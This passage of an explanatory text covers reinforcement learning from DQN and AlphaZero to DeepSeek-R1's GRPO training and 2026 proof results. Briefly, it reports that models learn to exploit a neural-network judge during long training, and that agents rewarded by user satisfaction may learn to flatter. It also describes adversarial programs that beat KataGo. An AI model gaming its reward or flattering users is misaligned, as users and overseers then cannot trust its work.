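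After each move DQN stored a record of the images before the move, the action, the reward and the images afterwards. Its memory held the latest million records and overwrote the oldest. DQN then drew 32 records at random and calculated an error for each one:

*δ* = *r* + *γ* × (highest *Q* after the move) − *Q* of the move made

This is the TD error, with the prediction for the best available action used as the next prediction. Suppose DQN predicted 2.0 for moving the paddle left in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The move earned 1 point, the best prediction afterwards was 1.5, and *γ* was 0.99. The error is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 − 2.0, or about 0.49, so the program would raise its prediction for that move in that situation. It would use backpropagation to calculate the change to each weight.

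Drawing old records at random solved a problem specific to learning from one's own behaviour. If DQN came to prefer moving left, nearly all its new experience would come from the left side of the screen. Training on that alone could spoil its play on the right, much as learning the penguin facts spoiled what had been learned about robins. The old records kept examples from the right side in the training. Replay also let the program learn from each experience several times.

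Experience replay also had roots in engineering. Long-Ji Lin had used it for robots by 1993, two years before McClelland and colleagues published their theory. Mnih and colleagues credited Lin and justified replay on statistical grounds. DeepMind's Dharshan Kumaran, quoted in R&D World, later described parts of the network as inspired by complementary learning systems, with a memory "akin to the hippocampus". The two fields had reached similar solutions to similar problems, partly independently, which is better evidence that replay is useful than a direct copy of the brain would have been.

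### Scores with and without replay

In 2013, DQN beat an expert human player at three of seven games. It averaged 168 points at Breakout against the human's 31, and won at Pong and the racing game Enduro. It came fairly close at Beam Rider but did far worse at the other three, including Seaquest, where it scored 1,705 against the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed these failures to the need for long-term strategies.

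A 2015 version played 49 games with the same design and settings, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The researchers scored each game on a scale where a random player gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%. DQN scored above 75% on 29 games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb, jump and fetch a key before earning any points.

DeepMind also ran a kind of test called an ablation, training versions without replay on five games. These runs were shorter than the main ones, and the table gives the best average score from each.

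| Game | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 10 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 142 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 2,868 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 1,003 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 373 |

Both versions in the table also used a second copy of the network, added in 2015, which calculated the targets and changed only at intervals. This kept the targets from shifting with every update. When DeepMind removed the copy but kept replay, the Breakout score fell only to 241, so replay mattered more in that game.

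The ablation does not separate the benefit of mixing experiences from that of repeating them. In 2016 DeepMind showed that a program could mix experiences without a replay memory. The program, called A3C, ran many copies of a game at once and learned from all of them, and it outperformed DQN. An animal can't be in many places at once, which may be one reason it needs replay.

### How DQN's replay differs from the brain's

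DQN picked records from its memory at random, with equal probability. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this gave no priority to important moments. Kumaran and colleagues argue that an animal's replay can favour events that matter to its goals. In 2015 DeepMind tried something closer to this by replaying records more often if they had produced large errors. This method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

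DQN stored the images themselves, and a million of them at 7,056 pixels each take up about 7 gigabytes. The hippocampus is thought to store something much more compressed. Gido van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias tested a method closer to this, described in UMass Amherst's *The Brain's Memory Abilities Inspire AI Experts in Making Neural Networks Less 'Forgetful'*. Their network generated rough internal versions of old examples and rehearsed those, so it did not have to store the originals. DQN also replayed single moves in shuffled order, while rats often replay a whole path through a maze in sequence.

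A larger difference is that DQN could not act on a stored memory. Its choices came entirely from its weights, and the records served only to train them. This resembles the hippocampus's role in training the cortex, but in the theory of McClelland and colleagues, the hippocampus also retrieves events to guide behaviour directly. A person who burns a hand on a pan can avoid that pan a minute later, before any slow training of the cortex. If DQN lost a life in an unusual way, it had a record of the event but would probably repeat the mistake until many small updates had changed its predictions.

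### How much play it needed

The tester had about two hours of practice at each game. The 2015 version of DQN trained for 50 million steps per game, or 200 million screen frames according to the documentation of CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning programs. At 60 frames a second, that is about 38 days of continuous play, roughly 460 times the tester's practice. The comparison favors the tester in one respect, because a person new to a game already knows what balls, ladders and keys do.

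Later programs narrowed the gap. Rainbow, from 2017, combined six improvements to DQN, including replaying experiences with larger prediction errors more often, and matched DQN's final performance after about 32 hours of play. Researchers then set a harder test of 26 games with about two hours of play each. EfficientZero, from Tsinghua University in 2021, was the first to exceed the human tester's level on both the mean and the median score. It learned a model of how the game responds to actions, called a world model, and used it to plan its moves and learn more from each experience.

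More rehearsal also helped. DQN replayed each record about eight times on average. BBF, a 2023 program from Google DeepMind and academic partners, replayed each one about 256 times and reached roughly the tester's level after two hours of play, without planning ahead. Its designers had to reset part of the network periodically, because so much training reduces a network's ability to learn.

Other researchers aimed to beat the tester at every game, including Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester at all 57 games in a standard set in 2020, but needed about 80 billion frames for the game that took it longest. Its successor, MEME, did the same in 2022 with 390 million frames.

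| Program | Games | Play per game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 49 | 38 days | Above 75% of the tester's level on 29 games |
| Agent57 (2020) | 57 | Up to about 42 years | Above the human baseline on all 57 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 26 | 2 hours | Median 109% of the tester's level |
| MEME (2022) | 57 | Up to about 75 days | Above the human baseline on all 57 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | 26 | 2 hours | Median 129% of the tester's level |

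On those 26 games, software now learns about as fast as a person, measured in hours of play. But the organizers picked games on which existing programs already made progress, which excluded Montezuma's Revenge. The human standard is also modest, because it comes from a tester with two hours' practice. Record holders score far more, so 129% does not make a program superhuman.

### Protecting memories branch by branch

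Replay protected what DQN had learned earlier in the same game. If DeepMind had switched the same network from Breakout to Pong, replay would not have protected its Breakout skills for long, because Pong would soon have filled the memory of a million records. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* called this kind of forgetting a fundamental limitation of neural networks. In 2017, it introduced a method that estimated how much each weight mattered to earlier games and made the important ones harder to change. With this method, a single network learned ten Atari games in sequence, though not as well as ten separate networks.

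Keeping all the old data does not entirely solve the problem either. When a network starts a new task, its performance on old ones often drops sharply and then recovers, even if it still rehearses them. Researchers call this the stability gap. According to the University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), scientists there and at KU Leuven hope to use such forgetting to study how people learn.

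The brain may also protect existing memories while it learns. In *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, Onasch, Miehl and colleagues (2026) built a computer model of neurons that learn separately in each of their branches, called dendrites. Inhibitory signals that depend on the context control which dendrites can change, and the rest keep their connections. One neuron can therefore store several memories on different branches and learn a new one without disturbing the others.

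SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the Munich research cluster involved, reports that the model could recall a whole memory from part of it and link memories across brain areas. In one task, it received sights it could not tell apart by vision alone. It learned to separate them by storing them on different branches according to the accompanying sound.

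No experiment has yet confirmed this mechanism, as The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) points out, but some findings in mice fit it. Infobae's *El hallazgo que cambia la forma de entender cómo las neuronas almacenan recuerdos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Attila Losonczy's group moved a water reward within a familiar virtual environment. The cell bodies of hippocampal neurons changed their activity at once, while some of their dendrites kept the old pattern. Another mouse study, reported by the German science news service idw, found cells that suppress calcium signals in dendrites and so stop the animal from updating a learned rule. These cells become less active during learning. Neither result shows that the brain selects a different set of branches for each memory, which is the model's central assumption.

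The network in *Avoiding Catastrophe* uses a related design. Its artificial dendrites recognize the current context and activate a different, partly overlapping set of units for each context. French's objection applies to both designs. The more strictly a network separates its memories, the less each can contribute to the others, and no one has yet shown that dendrites let the brain avoid this trade-off.

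## AlphaZero and the plan for a general trial-and-error learner

DQN picked each joystick move from its predictions alone, without looking ahead. That was enough for Breakout, but playing Go well requires working out how the opponent might reply. DeepMind's board-game programs therefore combined learning from reward with a search through possible moves, and from 2017 they surpassed the best humans without studying any human games. David Silver, who led much of this work, now runs a company that aims to reach superintelligence by trial and error. The plan depends on whether the method can work without the conveniences of a board game.

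### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The first AlphaGo programs learned from human experts' moves before playing against themselves. In March 2016, one of them beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started with random moves.

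AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for every possible move and a value that predicts the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that the program has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move that led there. It picks the move to follow by a score:

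score = *Q* + *P* / (1 + *N*)

*Q* is the average evaluation of the lines already tried through that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the program has tried it. The full formula also multiplies the second term by a factor that grows with the total number of simulations, so that the program does not permanently neglect any move.

Suppose there are three sensible moves. Move A captures two stones, B connects two weak groups, and C plays in an empty corner. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

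| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 | B | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 | B | +0.6 |

Capturing the stones (A) scores well in the first simulation. The second simulation goes one move deeper, to a reply that cuts the weak groups apart, and A's average falls to −0.2. The program then switches to B. If later evaluations of B stay around +0.5, it will have tried A twice and B eight times after ten simulations. The search therefore gives B a probability of 0.8 and A 0.2, although the network alone ranked A higher.

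Say the program plays B and goes on to win. It stores the position together with the search's probabilities and the result. Later, it trains the network on positions drawn at random from recent games, much as DQN trained on its old records. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

Here *z* is the actual result, *v* is the value the network predicted, *π* is the search's probability for a move and *p* is the network's. The sum runs over all the moves. If the network predicted a value of 0.1, the loss for this position is 0.81 + 1.07, or 1.88. If training changes the predicted value to 0.4 and the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.95. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives B a high probability from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

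Only part of this resembles what is known about the brain. The value corresponds to the prediction *V* in the TD formula, and the network learns from the gap between prediction and outcome. However, it uses the final result instead of the next moment's prediction. The tree search came from earlier Go programs, not neuroscience.

### Games, hours and opponents

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialized chips against its opponent's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games and from features that its designers chose.

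Silver, Hubert and colleagues then removed most of what was specific to Go (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Their program, AlphaZero, used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It played against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched 80,000.

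| Program and game | Training time | Games against itself | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100 wins against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero (larger), Go | 40 days | 29 million | 89 wins, 11 losses against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
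| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero trained so quickly because 5,000 chips were generating games at once. A person who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaZero played roughly 240 times that many. It reached superhuman skill, but it needed far more games to learn than people do.

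Learning from scratch also led to a different kind of play. Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict moves in human Go games. That network remained better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long chases across the board that human beginners learn early.

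*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. "General" describes the method, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play Go.

These programs count as superhuman because they beat opponents that had beaten the best humans. Their success depended on fixed rules, undisputed results and losses that did little harm. Go, chess and shogi share these features, which most human work lacks. AlphaZero used the rules as a perfect simulator to work out the position after every move it imagined. Playing against itself also gave it an opponent of exactly the right strength at every stage.

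The simulator remained important after training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower score was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

### MuZero learns its own rules

In 2019 DeepMind built MuZero, a program that could search without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learns a world model in three connected parts. The first turns the board or screen into an internal state, which is a set of numbers. The second takes that state and an imagined action and calculates the next state and the immediate reward. The third turns any state into move probabilities and a value. MuZero searches through these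 internal states instead of real positions.

MuZero trains its model by taking a stretch of a stored game, running the moves it made through the model for five steps, and comparing the predictions with the rewards, search results and outcomes that followed. The model's internal state does not have to resemble the board. Many earlier models were trained to predict every pixel of the next screen, and used much of their capacity on details that made no difference to play.

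MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on the standard set of 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times the human tester's. That took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. Another version learned from less play by using its newest network to search old games again for better moves. With as much play per game as the 2015 DQN, it reached a median of 731% of the tester's level, against 231% for Rainbow.

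MuZero planned without being given the rules, but it still practised in a perfect simulator that enforced them and kept score. The learned model also helped less in Atari than in Go. More search time kept improving MuZero's play in Go, whereas in Atari the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate in Atari. The model was also built on the assumption that each action has a single result, which is rarely true outside a game.

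### Programs that amateurs beat can beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether playing millions of games against itself removes a program's obvious weaknesses. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, entirely on games against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

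Their first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It worked when KataGo used little or no search, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule. They then trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring.

The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before its ring of stones was captured.

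The adversary is a poor player, and amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the tactic and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Other people have since used the tactic against several more Go programs.

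Defences have helped only in part. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them.

| Defence | What it achieved | How a new adversary did |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training | It stopped losing to the original adversary | Won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, at 65,536 simulations per move |
| The researchers trained KataGo against nine successive adversaries | It beat all the earlier ones | Won 81% at 512 simulations, with under 5% of the defender's training computation |
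| The researchers replaced the type of neural network | It reached professional level | Still beat it with a ring attack |

KataGo did become harder to exploit. The 56% required a newly trained adversary, and attacks on the version with nine rounds of training took more compute as it searched more. But nearly all the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, while KataGo seems to have learned each shape mostly separately. Because the problem survived a change of network type, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never have to learn to handle positions its own style doesn't produce. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites these exploits, along with another program's trouble with ladders,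 as a reason to check Go programs against exact proofs.

The comparison with humans is not entirely fair, because nobody can train a program for months against a frozen copy of a human professional. Such a program might find blind spots in people too. Still, a person who had lost a ring of stones would watch for it the next time. "Superhuman" therefore describes KataGo's results against opponents who play normally. In safety-critical work, a system with similar gaps could fail badly while reporting near certainty.

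### The Era of Experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025) argues that AI should return to learning from its own actions. Language models became general by imitating people, but Silver and Sutton believe that in the process the field gave up AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. They argue that imitation alone cannot produce new theorems or technologies, because these are not in the human record. An AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and no amount of reading would have corrected it. People corrected such beliefs by doing experiments.

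Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn continuously from a single stream of experience lasting months or years. It would act through computers, instruments and robots as well as conversation. It would develop its own ways of reasoning, since human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thought. Most importantly, its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. Developers often reward language models according to whether a human judge likes an answer, and a judge may reject a good idea that nobody has tried. If the agent wrote a cake recipe, for example, Silver and Sutton would have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted, instead of asking an expert to assess the recipe.

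Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans and generated 100 million more by trial and error. This is good evidence that experience can extend human knowledge. But software can check a formal proof as exactly as it can check the result of a Go game, and AlphaProof began with human work. The reinforcement learning that has since improved language models also builds on human text, so its success is better evidence for learning from experience than for doing without human data.

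### A learning rule that no one designed

Researchers wrote the learning rules of DQN and AlphaZero by hand. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a machine find one. They created many agents, each in its own environment, that all learned by a rule stored in a shared neural network, the "meta-network". It received each agent's predictions and rewards and determined how the agent should change. The meta-network began with random weights, so the first rule was useless. The researchers measured how well the agents performed, calculated how a change to the meta-network would have improved their performance, made that change and repeated the process.

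The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning the researchers had not specified. In a TD learner, the designer decides that *V* stands for future reward, but here the meta-network learned how to use the predictions. Some came to signal large rewards ahead or how varied the agent's future choices would be.

The team developed one rule on the 57 Atari games and tested it on two other sets of environments, whose screens and actions differed from Atari's. They then added those sets to the training to produce a second rule. Both rules worked in games that were not used to train either one, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or rivalled the best human-designed ones, and they improved as the researchers added more varied environments.

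Evolution may have found the TD rule in a similar way, over many generations, and each mouse uses that rule to learn within its lifetime. But Oh and colleagues discovered their rules in simulated environments with built-in scores, so their work improves how an agent learns from a reward but doesn't explain where the reward comes from.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, the company's goal is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge." Sutton is pursuing a separate approach at a company called Oak Lab.

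Silver plans to use no human data at all. This is stricter than the plan in the 2025 essay, which allows people to set an agent's goals and correct its rewards. Silver told Wired that human data was like a fossil fuel that had provided a shortcut, while self-learning was like a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. The same article lists robotics and power grids among the intended uses.

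Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. During the talks, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reported that a round of about $1 billion would be the largest first investment in any European start-up. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September, Kahn (2026) put the company's value at $5 billion in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. The six new "cofounders" include Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the discovered learning rule.

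This news concerns money, chips and staff, so the evidence for the company's method still comes mainly from the work of Silver and others at DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master is the best evidence for leaving out human data. But Go is unusually easy to learn without human data because every finished game has a winner, so even two players who move at random learn something from the result. An agent that acted at random in a laboratory would almost never make a stronger alloy, and would have nothing to learn from. DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

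### Learning without a simulator or a score

The main objection to the wider plan is that the world can't be simulated without heavy computation, and there is no agreed way to score success in it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning programs never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, but they think this is now possible.

They suggest taking scores from the many things people already measure, such as exam results, sales, energy use and heart rate. A neural network would combine these signals into a reward that fits the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the system would use those answers to adjust the reward. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

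This answers the complaint that there is nothing to measure, but it is less convincing on whether the measurements capture what people want. Some drugs lower the heart rate without making anyone fitter, and a student can pass a Spanish exam without being able to hold a conversation. User feedback would catch some of these failures, but a system that learns from users' satisfaction may also learn to flatter them. Feedback also comes too late if the harm is permanent or takes years to appear. Silver and Sutton accept that perfect alignment with what people want is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

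They would replace the simulator with a learned world model, which the agent keeps correcting by comparing its predictions with what happens. MuZero is the best evidence that planning in such a model can work. But MuZero learned from an enormous number of games with fixed rules, and its planning helped less in Atari than in Go. A health assistant would have to learn from people, who respond differently to the same advice and take weeks to show any effect.

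Having many users would give the assistant more trials. If a million people each followed eight-week fitness plans back to back, it would get about 6.5 million trials a year. AlphaZero played that many games of chess in under an hour and a half, and each game had an exact result. Silver and Sutton concede that physical experience, such as a drug trial, takes time. They count this as a possible safety benefit because it may slow an AI's self-improvement. It would also slow their route to superintelligence wherever the agent has to wait for real-world results.

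Animals learn in the real world without a scoreboard, so both difficulties can be overcome. But animals start with inborn rewards, and with reflexes that keep many of them alive while they learn. A learner with no human data would still need substitutes for both, and the people who choose its rewards would be supplying one of them.

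## Language models trained on right and wrong answers

Silver wants to build an agent that learns without human data. Companies train today's language models first on human writing, then by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but they did much worse on work that can't be marked simply right or wrong.

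### Reading first, practice second

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company began with a network of 671 billion weights, which it had trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, about as much text as 185 million novels. A network at this stage continues whatever text it receives. Given an exam question, it may write a solution or another question, because both often follow exam questions on the web.

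In the second stage, DeepSeek gave the model problems with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program checked the answer, giving a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers, but DeepSeek didn't grade the reasoning itself.

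The practice material for DeepSeek's models included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming problems and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. It also avoided using a neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge during long training.

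### One update, worked through

DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Suppose the problem is to count the ways five people can sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together. Rotating everyone around the table does not count as a new arrangement. The two sit together in 12 of the 24 possible arrangements, which leaves 12 as the answer. Treating the table as a row gives the wrong answer, 72.

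The model makes 16 attempts at the problem. They differ because it picks each token partly at random. Say four attempts end in 12 and the rest in 72 or something else. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, *A*, which depends on its reward *r* and on how the whole group did:

*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Backpropagation finds the weight changes that make the tokens of correct attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely, with each attempt weighted in proportion to its advantage.

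| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalize |

A rare success has a large effect, but if all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Two further terms keep the model from changing too fast. For each attempt, GRPO maximizes

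min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*

Here *ρ* is the attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits *ρ* to a set range, so making a successful attempt more likely brings no further gain once *ρ* passes the top of that range. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and *β* is 0.001.

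The numerator of the advantage formula is a reward prediction error, with the group's average reward as the prediction. Dopamine neurons and AlphaZero use a learned prediction instead. So does PPO, an older algorithm for language models, which trains a second network to make the prediction. DeepSeek dropped this second network because it is usually about as large as the language model itself, and because the final reward is hard to predict from a partial solution that the model may later correct.

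This simplification gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. GRPO relies on many attempts to average out these errors. It also depends on starting 16 times from exactly the same point, which no animal can do.

### From 15.6% to 77.9%

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to the network that had only learned to predict text, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games in its first three days.

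On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question. Both scores are well above the average human entrant's, but no higher than the best entrants'.

The model's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. In them, the model checked earlier steps and changed its approach more often, although the reward did not depend on either. Some of the improvement came from allowing longer solutions, as accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

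DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no human-written solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, but its earlier training text included many. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained much mathematics and code, which let the network produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started with random moves.

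### New abilities or better odds

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

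An invented example shows why *k* matters. Before training, a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B, so its average accuracy has risen from 3.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained one would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The original model also assigned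 high probability to the trained model's solutions. Training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve.

AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with hundreds of attempts can get some right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and concludes that the training promotes correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for lucky guesses on the hardest AIME problems each model solved. They found sound reasoning for five of the original model's six problems and four of the trained model's six. That is a very small sample, but luck cannot explain the programming results, because code that passes every test is almost never a guess.

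Other experiments tested whether models could learn something clearly new. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised separate mathematical skills and often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but they mostly failed when a problem needed two skills together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the opposite for programming puzzles. Models had little success for a long time, then improved abruptly and soon solved the training problems reliably. The same happened with a larger model from another family and with programs that simulate bouncing balls.

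*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests why the results differ. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In the paper's artificial task, the outcome depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with the new behaviour. The model learned that behaviour and applied it widely when the number was above a threshold, but below it training strengthened existing habits. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a success, so a run of 10,000 groups offers about 160 chances to learn. At one success in a billion, there would almost certainly be none. The paper tested only GRPO and one kind of behaviour, switching to another action after failures.

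*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar limit on combining skills. Reinforcement learning taught models that had seen examples of two-part problems to solve problems with three to five parts. It produced no improvement in models that had learned the individual skills but had seen no combined examples. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not prepare a model for combined tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original limits.

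The evidence suggests that this training can add an ability, provided the model already shows it occasionally by chance or has seen something similar. The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an existing one matters less for long tasks. If a proof needs 500 correct steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10²³. If training raises the success rate to 99.9% per step, the chance is 61%. The model could already do each step before training, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole proof.

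### The open problems that fell in 2026

Language models made their most striking progress in long proofs. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the six remaining problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that can act and use tools) proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

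The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents wrote 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

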